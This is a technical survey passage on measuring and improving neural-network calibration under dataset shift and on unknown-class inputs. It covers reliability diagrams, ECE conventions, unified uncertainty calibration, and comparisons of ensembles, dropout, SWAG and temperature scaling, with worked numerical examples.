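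Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) show in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* that a pooled diagram can hide poor calibration on individual datasets. They fitted one temperature to 76 sets of photographs together, made up of the undistorted ImageNet set and 75 sets from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of distortion at five strengths. The model was much worse calibrated on individual sets, such as the photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, than it appeared in the pooled diagram.

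The gap at each pooled point is a weighted average of the individual gaps at that confidence. If the pooled gap is small and some individual gaps are large, others must have the opposite sign. The pooled diagram also applies only to the benchmark's mix, which weights every distortion and strength equally. Images from a camera that produces mostly mild blur have a different mix and so a different curve.

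A separate diagram for each strength avoids the problem. Yu and colleagues also calculate the ECE for each set and average the results, which gives 0.1 in the blur example instead of the pooled value of 0. This average needs large sets, because noise inflates every ECE in it. For a collection of landmark photographs, Yu and colleagues used 20 bins and accepted sets of as few as 300 images, which have an average of 15 predictions per bin, so part of the error they measured there must be noise.

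### Calibrators designed for shift

Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's answers, so it can correct overconfidence only by lowering the confidences, which moves points left until they meet the diagonal. Many calibrators designed for shift work the same way but use extra information to decide how far to lower each confidence.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to make the calibration data harder, by randomly distorting the held-out photographs before fitting the calibrator. The model makes more mistakes on the distorted photographs, so the fitted temperature is usually higher. How well this works depends on how closely the distortions resemble the real shift. The method also applies the same correction to every test set, so it can make a model underconfident on familiar photographs.

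Zou and colleagues try to adapt the correction to the test set. They fit one temperature to the ordinary calibration data and another to a hard version, which contains all the wrong answers but only a tenth as many right ones. They then blend the two corrections, weighting the ordinary one by the model's mean confidence on the new inputs divided by its mean confidence on familiar ones.

Suppose the two temperatures are 2 and 10, and mean confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The weight is 0.75, and the method multiplies the scores by 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/10 = 0.4, equivalent to a temperature of 2.5. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, as in the cats and dogs example, the weight stays near 1 and the method corrects almost nothing. A method for graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a citation graph, has a similar weakness. It needs an estimate of accuracy on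 the unlabeled data, and *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as that estimate.

Other methods give each input its own temperature. Yu and colleagues fit a temperature to each of several labeled sets, such as data from different hospitals, and then use linear regression to predict the temperature for a new input from the network's internal features. This should work if a new hospital resembles one of the old ones or a mixture of them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to expect labeled sets that reliably cover future shifts.

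Tomani and colleagues' method needs only familiar data. At several layers of the network, it measures the distance from an input to one of its nearest training examples (the 50th nearest for CIFAR-10). The temperature is a constant plus a weighted sum of these distances. The weights cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. However, the method learns from familiar inputs how fast the temperature should rise with distance, and must extend that rule to inputs much further away. It also cannot correct for a new mix of patients if groups A and B are equally close to the training data.

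Energy-based calibration sets the temperature from the overall size of the scores, which the softmax discards. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 13, 11 and 10, but the energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, is about −3.2 for the first set and −13.2 for the second. To fit the method, researchers add a small number of images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures. These images belong to none of the model's classes, but they are meant to improve calibration on shifted inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary calibrators the same extra images to check whether any advantage came from the energy or only from the images.

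They also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. A single correction for all inputs can't avoid this trade-off in the two-hospital example, because a confidence of 0.72 is right for the second hospital but 0.08 too low for the first. A calibrator that sets a temperature for each input can avoid it if it can tell the groups apart. It could then give group A a confidence of 0.9 and group B 0.7, which would be right at both hospitals.

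## What does a diagram measure when the input belongs to no known class?

A reliability diagram needs a record of which answers were right, but an input from an unknown class, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier, has no right answer among the model's classes. To include such inputs, a researcher has to decide how to score them, and the resulting diagram depends heavily on that decision.

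When an input belongs to no known class, the simplest way to score the model is to count every answer as wrong. Another is to give the model an extra class for inputs that fit none of the others. Ovadia and colleagues avoid choosing how to score these inputs by using plots that don't require labels for them.

### Counting every answer as wrong

If every answer counts as wrong, the accuracy is 0 in every bin, and all the points lie along the bottom of the diagram. On unknown-class inputs alone, the ECE becomes

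$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_i$$

which is the mean confidence. If a network gives 100 house numbers a confidence of 0.9 and another 100 a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is 0.7. The choice of bins makes no difference, and the diagram adds nothing to the confidence histogram.

The ECE on unknown-class inputs cannot fall below 1/*K* for a network with *K* classes, because confidence cannot. The minimum is 0.5 for a two-class network, 0.1 for a ten-class network and 0.001 for a 1,000-class ImageNet network. A two-class network that is as uncertain as it can be therefore has a higher ECE than a 1,000-class network with a mean confidence of 0.3, even though 0.3 is 300 times the larger network's minimum. ECEs on unknown-class inputs are comparable only between models with the same number of classes.

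The convention also rewards low confidence without limit. Raising the temperature brings every confidence closer to 1/*K*, so the temperature that scores best on these inputs is infinite. Confidences scaled this way would be useless on familiar inputs, so a fair test must include those too.

### How the share of unknown inputs changes the result

Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 inputs from known classes and gets 900 of them right. Its point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. We then add 200 inputs from unknown classes, and the network assigns them a confidence of 0.9 too. All 200 count as errors, so accuracy falls to 900/1,200 = 0.75 and the point drops to 0.15 below the diagonal.

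In general, if a share *u* of the answers at some confidence are for unknown-class inputs, and the accuracy on the familiar ones is *a*, the pooled accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = (1-u)\,a$$

Here *u* is 1/6, so the accuracy is 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.75. This is the most extreme effect of a changed mix of patients, because one group has an accuracy of zero.

The share can also decide which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose method C has an ECE of 0.01 on familiar inputs and a mean confidence of 0.80 on unknown ones. Method D has an ECE of 0.05 on familiar inputs and a mean confidence of 0.60 on unknown ones. If familiar and unknown inputs never fall in the same bin, their gaps cannot cancel, and the ECEs on the mixture are

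$$\text{ECE}_C = (1-u)\times 0.01 + u \times 0.80 \qquad \text{ECE}_D = (1-u)\times 0.05 + u \times 0.60$$

| Share of unknown inputs | ECE of C | ECE of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.105 |
| 1/6 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 30% | 0.247 | 0.215 |

C ranks higher when the share is below one sixth, and D ranks higher above that. A researcher who adds 1,000 images of house numbers to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs would prefer C, and one who adds 5,000 would prefer D, even though neither method has changed.

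A badly calibrated method can look perfectly calibrated when familiar and unknown inputs share bins. Suppose a method gives every input a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 96% of the familiar ones. It is underconfident by 0.16 on those inputs and overconfident by 0.8 on the unknown ones, where it is always wrong. If one sixth of the inputs are unknown, the pooled accuracy is 5/6 × 0.96 = 0.80, so the point lies on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. The first network in this section, which was calibrated on familiar inputs, has an ECE of 0.15 on a mixture with the same share of unknown inputs.

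A pooled diagram is still meaningful if its share of unknown inputs matches the share the model will meet in use. If one in six of a hospital's scans shows a disease missing from the network's list, then 75% is the accuracy the hospital will see at confidence 0.9. But hospitals rarely know this share in advance, and the share in a benchmark usually reflects only how many images of each kind the researchers included. Reporting familiar and unknown inputs separately is safer, because readers can then estimate the result for the share that applies to them. They also need the counts in each bin if both kinds of input fall in the same bins.

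When unknown inputs make up a small share of the test set, a good overall score is weak evidence of good calibration on them. Adding 10 of them to 1,000 familiar ones can raise the ECE by at most about 0.01, even if the model is certain of all 10 answers. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, make a similar point about measures calculated over a whole test set, where familiar data dominate. They tested six methods on synthetic two-class data, using "out-of-distribution" to mean points far from the training data, not points from a new class. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four based on neural networks, which included an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, consistently became more uncertain where training data were lacking. Grefsrud and colleagues used only three datasets and warn against generalizing from the results.

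### Adding a "none of these" class

Adding a "none of these" class to a model with *K* classes gives it *K* + 1 possible answers. The new answer is correct for any input from an unknown class, such as a house number, but wrong for a cat if cats are a known class. Accuracy on unknown-class inputs is then no longer zero by definition, so the ordinary ECE can be calculated on them.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, build such a class from the network's usual class scores and a separate uncertainty score *u*(*x*), which should be high for inputs unlike the training data. This score could be the distance, in the network's internal features, from an input to its nearest neighbors among familiar examples.

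The usual way to combine an uncertainty score with class probabilities is a rule called reject-or-classify. It outputs "none of these" when the score exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary class probabilities otherwise. Practitioners often set the threshold so that the rule rejects 5% of held-out familiar inputs. The rule's probability for "none of these" is always 0 or 1, so even an input just above the threshold is rejected with complete certainty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that these probabilities are not calibrated. They also object that the rule ignores the class scores when it rejects an input, so it may reject one that is easy to classify.

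Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, has four steps:

1. Fit a temperature *T* on held-out familiar inputs, as in ordinary temperature scaling.
2. Calculate the uncertainty score of each held-out input and find the 5% with the highest scores.
3. Change the labels of that 5% to "none of these".
4. Fit a function *g* that converts an uncertainty score into a class score, by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on the relabeled data.

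The softmax then includes the extra score:

$$p_{\text{none}} = \frac{\exp(g(u(x)))}{\exp(g(u(x))) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a photograph of a teapot gets scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse after temperature scaling. The plain network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.84. If the teapot's uncertainty score converts to an extra score of 4 for "none of these", that option gets a probability of 0.70 and "cat" falls to 0.26.

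The extra class also separates two situations that look alike in a plain softmax. In an example from Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, a network distinguishes cows from camels. A photograph too blurry to tell which animal it shows might get probabilities of 0.4 for cow, 0.6 for camel and 0 for neither. A photograph of a screwdriver should get most of its probability on "neither". A plain two-class network might give both photographs a confidence of about 0.6, although a sharper photograph would help only with the animal.

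Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared their method with reject-or-classify on ImageNet, using four uncertainty scores and five sets of unknown-class images. Their method had the lower ECE in all 20 comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. On shifted photographs the differences were mostly small, but with the nearest-neighbor score the ECE rose by 1.6 points on corrupted photographs and by 2.9 on artistic renditions. They split the ImageNet data only once, so the results have no error bars.

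The choice of uncertainty score mattered more than the choice between the two methods. With reject-or-classify, a score based on the network's largest class score gave an ECE of 6.2% on familiar test photographs and 22.6% on unknown-class photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images. A score based on the distance to the nearest class average gave 21.4% on the familiar photographs and 7.3% on the unknown ones. The averages of these ECEs, weighted by the share of each kind of input, are equal when about half the inputs are unknown. So with real networks too, the comparison depends on the share of unknown inputs, as it did in the example of methods C and D.

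Even with the extra class, calibration depends on the share of unknown inputs. Suppose a model assigns "none of these" a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 familiar and 100 unknown inputs. This is calibrated because half the inputs are unknown. If the number of unknown inputs falls to 50, only a third are unknown, and 0.5 is too high. Unified uncertainty calibration cannot learn the real share because it is fitted to data with no inputs from unknown classes. In that data, 5% of the inputs carry the extra label by construction, and those inputs are unusual examples of familiar classes.

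The method can also miss an unusual input that gets a very high class score. Reject-or-classify would reject this input because of its uncertainty score, but in the joint softmax the class score can exceed the uncertainty score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this the "Dunning-Kruger" region, where the network has seen little data but is highly confident. Uncertainty scores calculated from the classifier's internal features have a different problem, because the classifier discards information that its task doesn't require. If color never mattered in training, for example, a known shape in a new color may look familiar. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz see an advantage in building the score separately from the classifier, since the discarded information may help flag unfamiliar inputs, but they expect any model to miss most features.

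Scoring "none of these" as an extra class also causes a problem on familiar inputs, where that answer always counts as an error. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs therefore produces an error rate of roughly 5% from rejections alone. A hospital might not regard these rejections as errors, since sending a hard scan to a doctor is often the right decision.

Some methods add a class with a different meaning. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, use an extra class for every input that the original network misclassifies, whether or not its true class is on the list. The network keeps its original answer, and the extra class only adjusts the confidence. One of their two formulas is

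$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{p_{\text{answer}}\,(1-p_{\text{wrong}})}$$

If the teapot had a probability of 0.26 for "cat" and 0.70 for the extra class, the confidence in "cat" would be √(0.26 × 0.30), or about 0.28. The diagram for this method still shows how often the original answer is right, so accuracy on unknown inputs is zero. The method also needs labeled examples from the new data. A simplified version needs fewer because it refits only a few parameters for each new dataset, about a dozen for a ten-class network.

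Methods with an extra class are hard to compare with plain networks, ensembles or dropout. Ovadia and colleagues leave extra-class methods out of their comparison partly because some of them train on examples of unknown inputs, which gives them information that the other methods lack.

### Accuracy above a confidence threshold

An accuracy-versus-confidence curve shows how accurate a model would be if it answered only when its confidence was high enough. For each threshold *τ*, the researcher keeps the answers with confidence of at least *τ* and calculates their accuracy:

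$$\text{acc}(\tau) = \frac{\text{right answers with } \hat{p}_i \ge \tau}{\text{all answers with } \hat{p}_i \ge \tau}$$

The horizontal axis shows the threshold, so each point covers all the answers above it, not just those in one bin.

Suppose a network gives 600 familiar inputs a confidence of 0.95 and gets 570 right, and gives another 400 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 280 right. It is calibrated on these inputs. The network is also given 200 inputs from unknown classes, and it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 40 of them and 0.7 to the other 160. If every answer on an unknown-class input counts as wrong, accuracy over all 1,200 answers is 850/1,200, or 71%. Among only the answers with confidence above 0.9, accuracy is 570/640, or 89%.

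A calibrated model's accuracy above a threshold is at least as high as the threshold, apart from noise, because every answer it keeps has at least that confidence. The 89% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 therefore shows some overconfidence on the mixture. The curve also matches how a hospital would use the model, accepting its answers automatically above a threshold and having a doctor review the rest.

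But the curve still depends on the share of unknown inputs. If there were 400 of them instead of 200, in the same proportions at each confidence, the accuracy above 0.9 would be 570/680, or 84%. The curve also doesn't show how many answers remain. A method that keeps only 50 answers above 0.9 could be 100% accurate there, but it would leave the other 1,150 inputs for people to handle. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also plot the number of answers above each threshold.

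Two methods may also differ at a given threshold only because their confidences are on different scales. If the network's confidences of 0.95 and 0.7 fell to 0.85 and 0.6, no answers would remain above 0.9, but the more confident group would still contain the same inputs. Comparing methods at thresholds that keep the same number of answers avoids this problem, but it no longer tests whether the confidences are calibrated.

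### Entropy histograms

Another option is to plot how uncertain the model is without scoring its answers at all. The usual measure is the entropy of the class probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log *K*, when all *K* classes are equally probable. The teapot's probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

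Entropy uses all the probabilities, whereas confidence uses only the largest. The vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The first entropy is lower because the model assigns no probability to the third class.

Researchers draw separate histograms of entropy for familiar and unknown inputs. Ovadia and colleagues describe high entropy on unknown inputs as the desired result. Drawing the histograms requires no convention for marking answers right or wrong, and because they are separate, their shapes do not depend on the share of unknown inputs.

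The histogram for unknown inputs can be misleading on its own. A high temperature raises the entropy on every input, so a method's high entropy on house numbers may not be specific to unknown inputs. Even with the histogram for known inputs alongside it, the plots have no equivalent of the diagonal to show how high the entropy should be. They can show that one method is more uncertain than another on unknown inputs, but not that either is calibrated.

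### Scores for detecting unknown inputs

Detection scores measure how well a model's uncertainty separates unknown inputs from familiar ones. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which was used earlier to compare right answers with wrong ones. For detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

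In the example with 1,000 familiar and 200 unknown inputs, 60% of the familiar inputs have a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of the unknown ones have 0.7. If we pair each unknown input with each familiar one, the unknown input has the lower confidence in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and the two tie in another 44%. If low confidence counts as high uncertainty and ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

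The AUROC doesn't change if the researcher doubles the number of unknown inputs, as long as they are of the same kind. But when someone uses the detector, the share of unknown inputs affects how many of the flagged inputs are unknown. If the hospital reviews every scan with a confidence below 0.9, it reviews 160 of the 200 unknown inputs and 400 of the 1,000 familiar ones, so 29% of the reviewed scans are unknown. With only 10 unknown inputs, it would review 8 of them and the same 400 familiar ones, so 2% of the reviewed scans would be unknown.

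A high AUROC also doesn't show whether the confidences are calibrated, because AUROC depends only on their order. If every familiar input had a confidence of 0.99 and every unknown one 0.98, the AUROC would be 1, but none of the unknown scans would fall below the hospital's threshold of 0.9 and be sent to a doctor.

Improving the AUROC can make calibration worse. Suppose the network raised its confidence from 0.7 to 0.95 on the 400 harder familiar inputs and left the unknown ones unchanged. The AUROC would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. But accuracy on familiar inputs would still be 85%, so the network would be overconfident by 0.10 on inputs where it had been calibrated. Low confidence on a familiar input can lower the AUROC even when that confidence matches the network's accuracy.

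Detection results also depend on which unknown inputs the researcher chooses. In their ImageNet experiment, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used reject-or-classify with one threshold for all the test sets. With ASH, an uncertainty score that simplifies the network's internal features, the method failed to reject 16% of the iNaturalist images and 83% of those in SSB-Hard, whose unknown classes look similar to ImageNet's own.

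### Is maximal uncertainty the right goal?

Several of these measures assume that a model should be as uncertain as possible about an unknown-class input. Grefsrud and colleagues give a statistical argument for something close to this. Suppose a two-class model has seen *N* training examples similar to a new input, and *s* of them belonged to class 1. A simple estimate of the probability of class 1 is

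$$\hat{P} = \frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where *α* sets how strongly the estimate leans toward 0.5. With *α* = 0, the estimate is correct on average, as calibration requires. But after a single example of class 1, it gives that class a probability of 1, which is far too confident. With *α* = 1, the estimate after one example is 2/3, and with no examples it is 1/2. Where data are plentiful, *α* hardly matters, since 900 examples out of 1,000 give 0.899 instead of 0.9.

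Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that a bias toward 0.5 is desirable where training data are scarce, even though it makes perfect calibration impossible by definition. They therefore want to discuss calibration on familiar data separately from predictions on inputs far from that data. Their argument assumes that the new input belongs to one of the two classes and that the model has no other information about it.

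A model often has some information about an input that belongs to none of its classes. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives the example of a digit classifier that sees the letter "B", which looks like an 8, or perhaps a squashed 13, but certainly not like a 2. Giving all ten digits the same probability would discard that information, so the review considers maximal entropy a mistake here. The example follows the review's description of a method that would clearly win on an entropy histogram, because it was far more uncertain than its competitors when trained on digits and tested on letters.

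Whether a method should rank higher for giving all ten digits equal probability when the input is a letter depends on what the probabilities are for. Suppose a model with a "none of these" class gives the letter a probability of 0.90 for that class, 0.08 for "8" and 0.02 for the other nine digits together. If the input is known to be a digit, the probability of "8" is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. A plain ten-class network has to assume that the input is a digit, and on that assumption its confidence of 0.8 in "8" would be reasonable. But if every answer counts as wrong, this confidence adds a gap of 0.8 to the diagram, while equal probabilities add a gap of only 0.1.

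A post office reading zip codes can usually assume that every input belongs to a known class. A mark that looks like a "B" is probably a badly written 8, so it is a shifted input that still has a correct label. In a hospital, however, a scan may show a disease that is missing from the network's list, and choosing the most similar disease on the list could lead to the wrong treatment.

The review suggests testing methods on decision problems that specify what good behavior on unfamiliar inputs would be. The hospital from the first section is one such problem. A doctor's review costs 1, a wrong diagnosis costs 20, and any scan with confidence below 0.95 goes to a doctor. Suppose 200 scans show a disease missing from the list. One network gives all of them a confidence of 0.80. Another gives half of them 0.98 and the other half 0.22, for a mean of 0.60. If every answer counts as wrong, each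 network's ECE equals its mean confidence, so the second network scores better. But the first network sends all 200 scans to a doctor, at a total cost of 200. The second sends only 100 and misdiagnoses the other 100 patients, at a total cost of 2,100.

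## Which uncertainty methods stay best calibrated under shift?

In the main comparisons on shifted inputs, ensembles usually rank first, but the order of the other methods depends on the data and the measure. Most published results are ECEs, and few studies print reliability diagrams for the shifted inputs, so readers can often see how large a method's calibration error is but not whether the method is overconfident or underconfident.

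### Distorted photographs

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison that later studies still measure their findings against. For each method, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested the networks on 80 distorted versions of each test set (16 types of distortion at five strengths). They show the results as box plots of ECE, not as reliability diagrams, and list the quartiles in an appendix. In each group of three numbers, a quarter of the 80 versions had an ECE below the first, half below the second, and three quarters below the third.

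| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Variational network | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | – |

The ensemble's advantage is mostly in the upper quartile, where the errors are largest. On CIFAR-10, its upper quartile is 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling, although both of those methods have a lower first quartile than the ensemble and dropout has a slightly lower median. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper quartile is less than half that of any other method in the table.

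Temperature scaling and dropout both start with low ECE on CIFAR-10 but lose much of that advantage under the more damaging distortions. For each, the upper quartile of ECE is about eight times the lower quartile, compared with five times for the plain network and less than four times for the ensemble. This is expected for temperature scaling, because the temperature was fitted to undistorted photographs. It still has a lower ECE than the plain network at every quartile on both datasets.

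The boxes show how much the ECE varies between distortions, not how much it would vary if the researchers trained the networks again, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another. On CIFAR-10, for example, dropout's median ECE of 0.034 is too close to the ensemble's 0.037 to rank dropout higher.

An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might explain its results. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of the plain and dropout networks. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. They were still much smaller than ten networks together, but the result suggests that size alone does not produce the advantage. Enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 networks helped, but five gave most of the gain.

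### Digits and advertisements

The order was different on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network on upright digits and tested it on digits they had rotated or moved sideways. The variational network had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits, but the best Brier score by a clear margin once the shift was large. The methods had nearly the same accuracy under shift, so most of the difference in Brier score must come from their confidences. The variational network was less confident in general, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often.

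This result did not carry over to larger problems. Variational networks of this kind were hard to train on ImageNet, so the table has no ImageNet entry for them. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not predict their ranking on other datasets. Good results on rotated digits alone are therefore weak evidence that a new method will stay calibrated on other data.

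Ensembles also lost their lead in ECE on Criteo, a dataset for predicting ad clicks. The researchers simulated shift by replacing the values of its 26 categorical features at random, with a set probability. Dropout had the lowest median ECE at 0.085, followed by the plain network at 0.097, the ensemble at 0.100 and temperature scaling at 0.113. Temperature scaling was worse than no correction at every quartile.

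The ensemble still had the best median Brier score on Criteo, although dropout overtook it once the researchers randomized more than 60% of the values. The ensemble's reliability term, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, was also the best over most of the range. Two measures of calibration thus ranked the methods differently on the same predictions. One reason this can happen is that the reliability term squares each gap, so it penalizes a few large gaps more than many small ones.

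### Unknown classes in the same study

Ovadia and colleagues also tested the digit networks on inputs from unknown classes, using images of letters from the NotMNIST dataset. Most methods made high-confidence, low-entropy predictions on these letters. The variational network was more uncertain than the others, as it had been on rotated digits.

Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods when the CIFAR-10 networks were given photographs of house numbers, but its ECE on distorted photographs rose far above the ensemble's. High entropy on unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to rank a method first, because a high temperature also raises entropy on familiar inputs.

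In two other tests, the researchers mixed familiar inputs with inputs from unknown classes and plotted the accuracy of answers above each confidence threshold. One test used newsgroup posts, the other DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria. Ensembles did best in both. On the bacteria, however, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, so it made more than three times as many errors on them as the confidences implied.

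### SWAG and a change of photo collection

Maddox and colleagues did publish diagrams for shifted inputs, using their format in which overconfident points lie above the line. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, a collection of photographs with a similar set of classes but a different image distribution. This is a milder and more natural shift than heavy blur. The diagrams show SWAG closer to the line than temperature scaling, and the ECEs agree:

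| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.215 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Averaged weights | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.141 |
| Averaged weights with temperature scaling | 0.209 | 0.165 | 0.137 |
| SWAG | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The columns are three network designs. "Averaged weights" is a single network that uses the mean of the weights SWAG collects, without sampling around it. Its rows help show where SWAG's advantage comes from. Averaging the weights lowered the ECE a little, temperature scaling hardly changed it, and sampling lowered it by roughly 30% or more.

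SWAG's lower ECE must come from better confidences, because it was slightly less accurate than the averaged network. On STL-10, the WideResNet classified 76.8% of photographs correctly with ordinary training, 77.5% with averaged weights and 77.1% with SWAG. This comparison separates the effect of confidence from that of accuracy better than most comparisons with ensembles, where the two change together.

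SWAG was better calibrated than temperature scaling on STL-10, but not on familiar ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, its ECE was 0.020 on one network and 0.028 on another, while temperature scaling achieved 0.019 and 0.018. Based on the STL-10 results, choosing temperature scaling from the ImageNet figures alone would have been a mistake for shifted photographs.

The evidence for SWAG under shift is narrow. It comes from one pair of photo collections, and for two of the three network designs the published spread between runs is zero, which suggests a single run. The STL-10 table also has no ensemble of separately trained networks, though Maddox and colleagues did compare SWAG with such ensembles on unshifted CIFAR-100 photographs, using negative log-likelihood (lower is better). SWAG scored 0.660, better than an ensemble of three networks (0.692) but slightly worse than one of five (0.648).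 Combining the two methods in an ensemble of three SWAG models gave the best of these scores, 0.618.

"A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning" also tested unknown classes by training on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measuring the difference between the entropy histograms for the known and unknown classes. SWAG had the largest difference, but its lead was small, unlike its clear lead on shifted photographs. It scored 3.31, compared with 3.14 for the plain network and 3.04 for dropout.

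### Do newer architectures need a special method?

Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on familiar data usually did not lead to better calibration under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* seems to contradict this, finding that the models best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were also the best calibrated on several shifted datasets.

The study compares network architectures rather than uncertainty methods. The architectures range from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions. The shifted test images include the distorted ImageNet set, a newly collected ImageNet test set, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they were hard for a 50-layer network to classify. The main plots for these images show ECE against classification error.

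Calibration and accuracy both got worse as the distortions became stronger, as in the earlier comparison. But the ECE of the vision transformers and MLP-Mixer rose more slowly than that of other architectures, before and after temperature scaling. Accuracy and calibration were also strongly correlated on the shifted sets. One of the sets may favor the newer designs, because its photographs were chosen for being misclassified by a convolutional network, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. The other sets were not selected this way and showed a similar pattern.

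Both findings can hold because they concern different choices. Suppose an older network has an ECE of 0.06 on familiar photographs and 0.20 on shifted ones, while a newer one has 0.02 and 0.05. The newer network is better calibrated on both, so the familiar photographs are enough to choose between the two architectures. Now suppose temperature scaling reduces the older network's ECE to 0 and 0.12. It is now the better calibrated network on familiar photographs, but its ECE on shifted ones is still more than twice the newer network's. Temperature scaling fits the older network's confidence to its accuracy on familiar photographs, but doesn't make it better at recognizing distorted objects.

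The link between accuracy and calibration should be interpreted with care, because noise in the ECE also depends on accuracy. For one family of networks on in-distribution ImageNet photographs, the researchers found that ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the slope was positive or negative. They used 100 equal-count bins for their main results and repeated the analysis with other versions of the ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The relationships between families stayed largely the same, so the advantage of the newer designs is better supported than a ranking of two similar models within one family.

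### Real changes of scanner, hospital and place

Conclusions from synthetic distortions may not apply to the shifts that occur when a model is in use, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on eight image tasks with naturally occurring shifts. They trained 420 models with five training losses and compared ten ways of recalibrating them afterwards.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted images |
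|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, Entity30 | Everyday photographs | 17 and 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location, class proportions |
| DomainNet | Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs become paintings, sketches, clip art and other images |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| CXR | Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, class proportions |
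| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Camera, patients, class proportions |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | 2 | Staining, hospital |

Every test image belongs to one of the model's classes, so these are shifted inputs. The researchers report ECEs and whole-vector Brier scores, mostly in plots, and include no reliability diagrams. Some test sets are small. One mammography scanner contributed only 498 images, too few to measure a small calibration error on that scanner alone. Averages over several models and scanners are less noisy, but the researchers tested every model for a scanner on the same images, so averaging over models does not remove all the noise.

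The best recalibration methods for a single network were energy-based calibration and ordinary calibrators fitted with the same texture photographs. The test images did not include these textures.

Temperature scaling with texture images works as follows:

1. Collect the usual labeled validation images from the familiar data.
2. Add texture images equal to about a tenth of that number.
3. Give each texture image a label that spreads the probability evenly over all *K* classes.
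4. Fit one temperature to the combined set by minimizing the cross-entropy loss.

Lower confidence matches the even labels better, so the fitted temperature rises. In the earlier two-class example, a temperature of 1.8 gave the network a confidence of 0.90, which matched its accuracy on familiar photographs. If the network gives texture images the same scores, adding one texture image for every ten familiar photographs raises the temperature to about 2.2 and lowers the confidence to about 0.86. On blurred photographs, where the network is right 70% of the time, its overconfidence falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but it becomes underconfident by 0.04 on familiar photographs.

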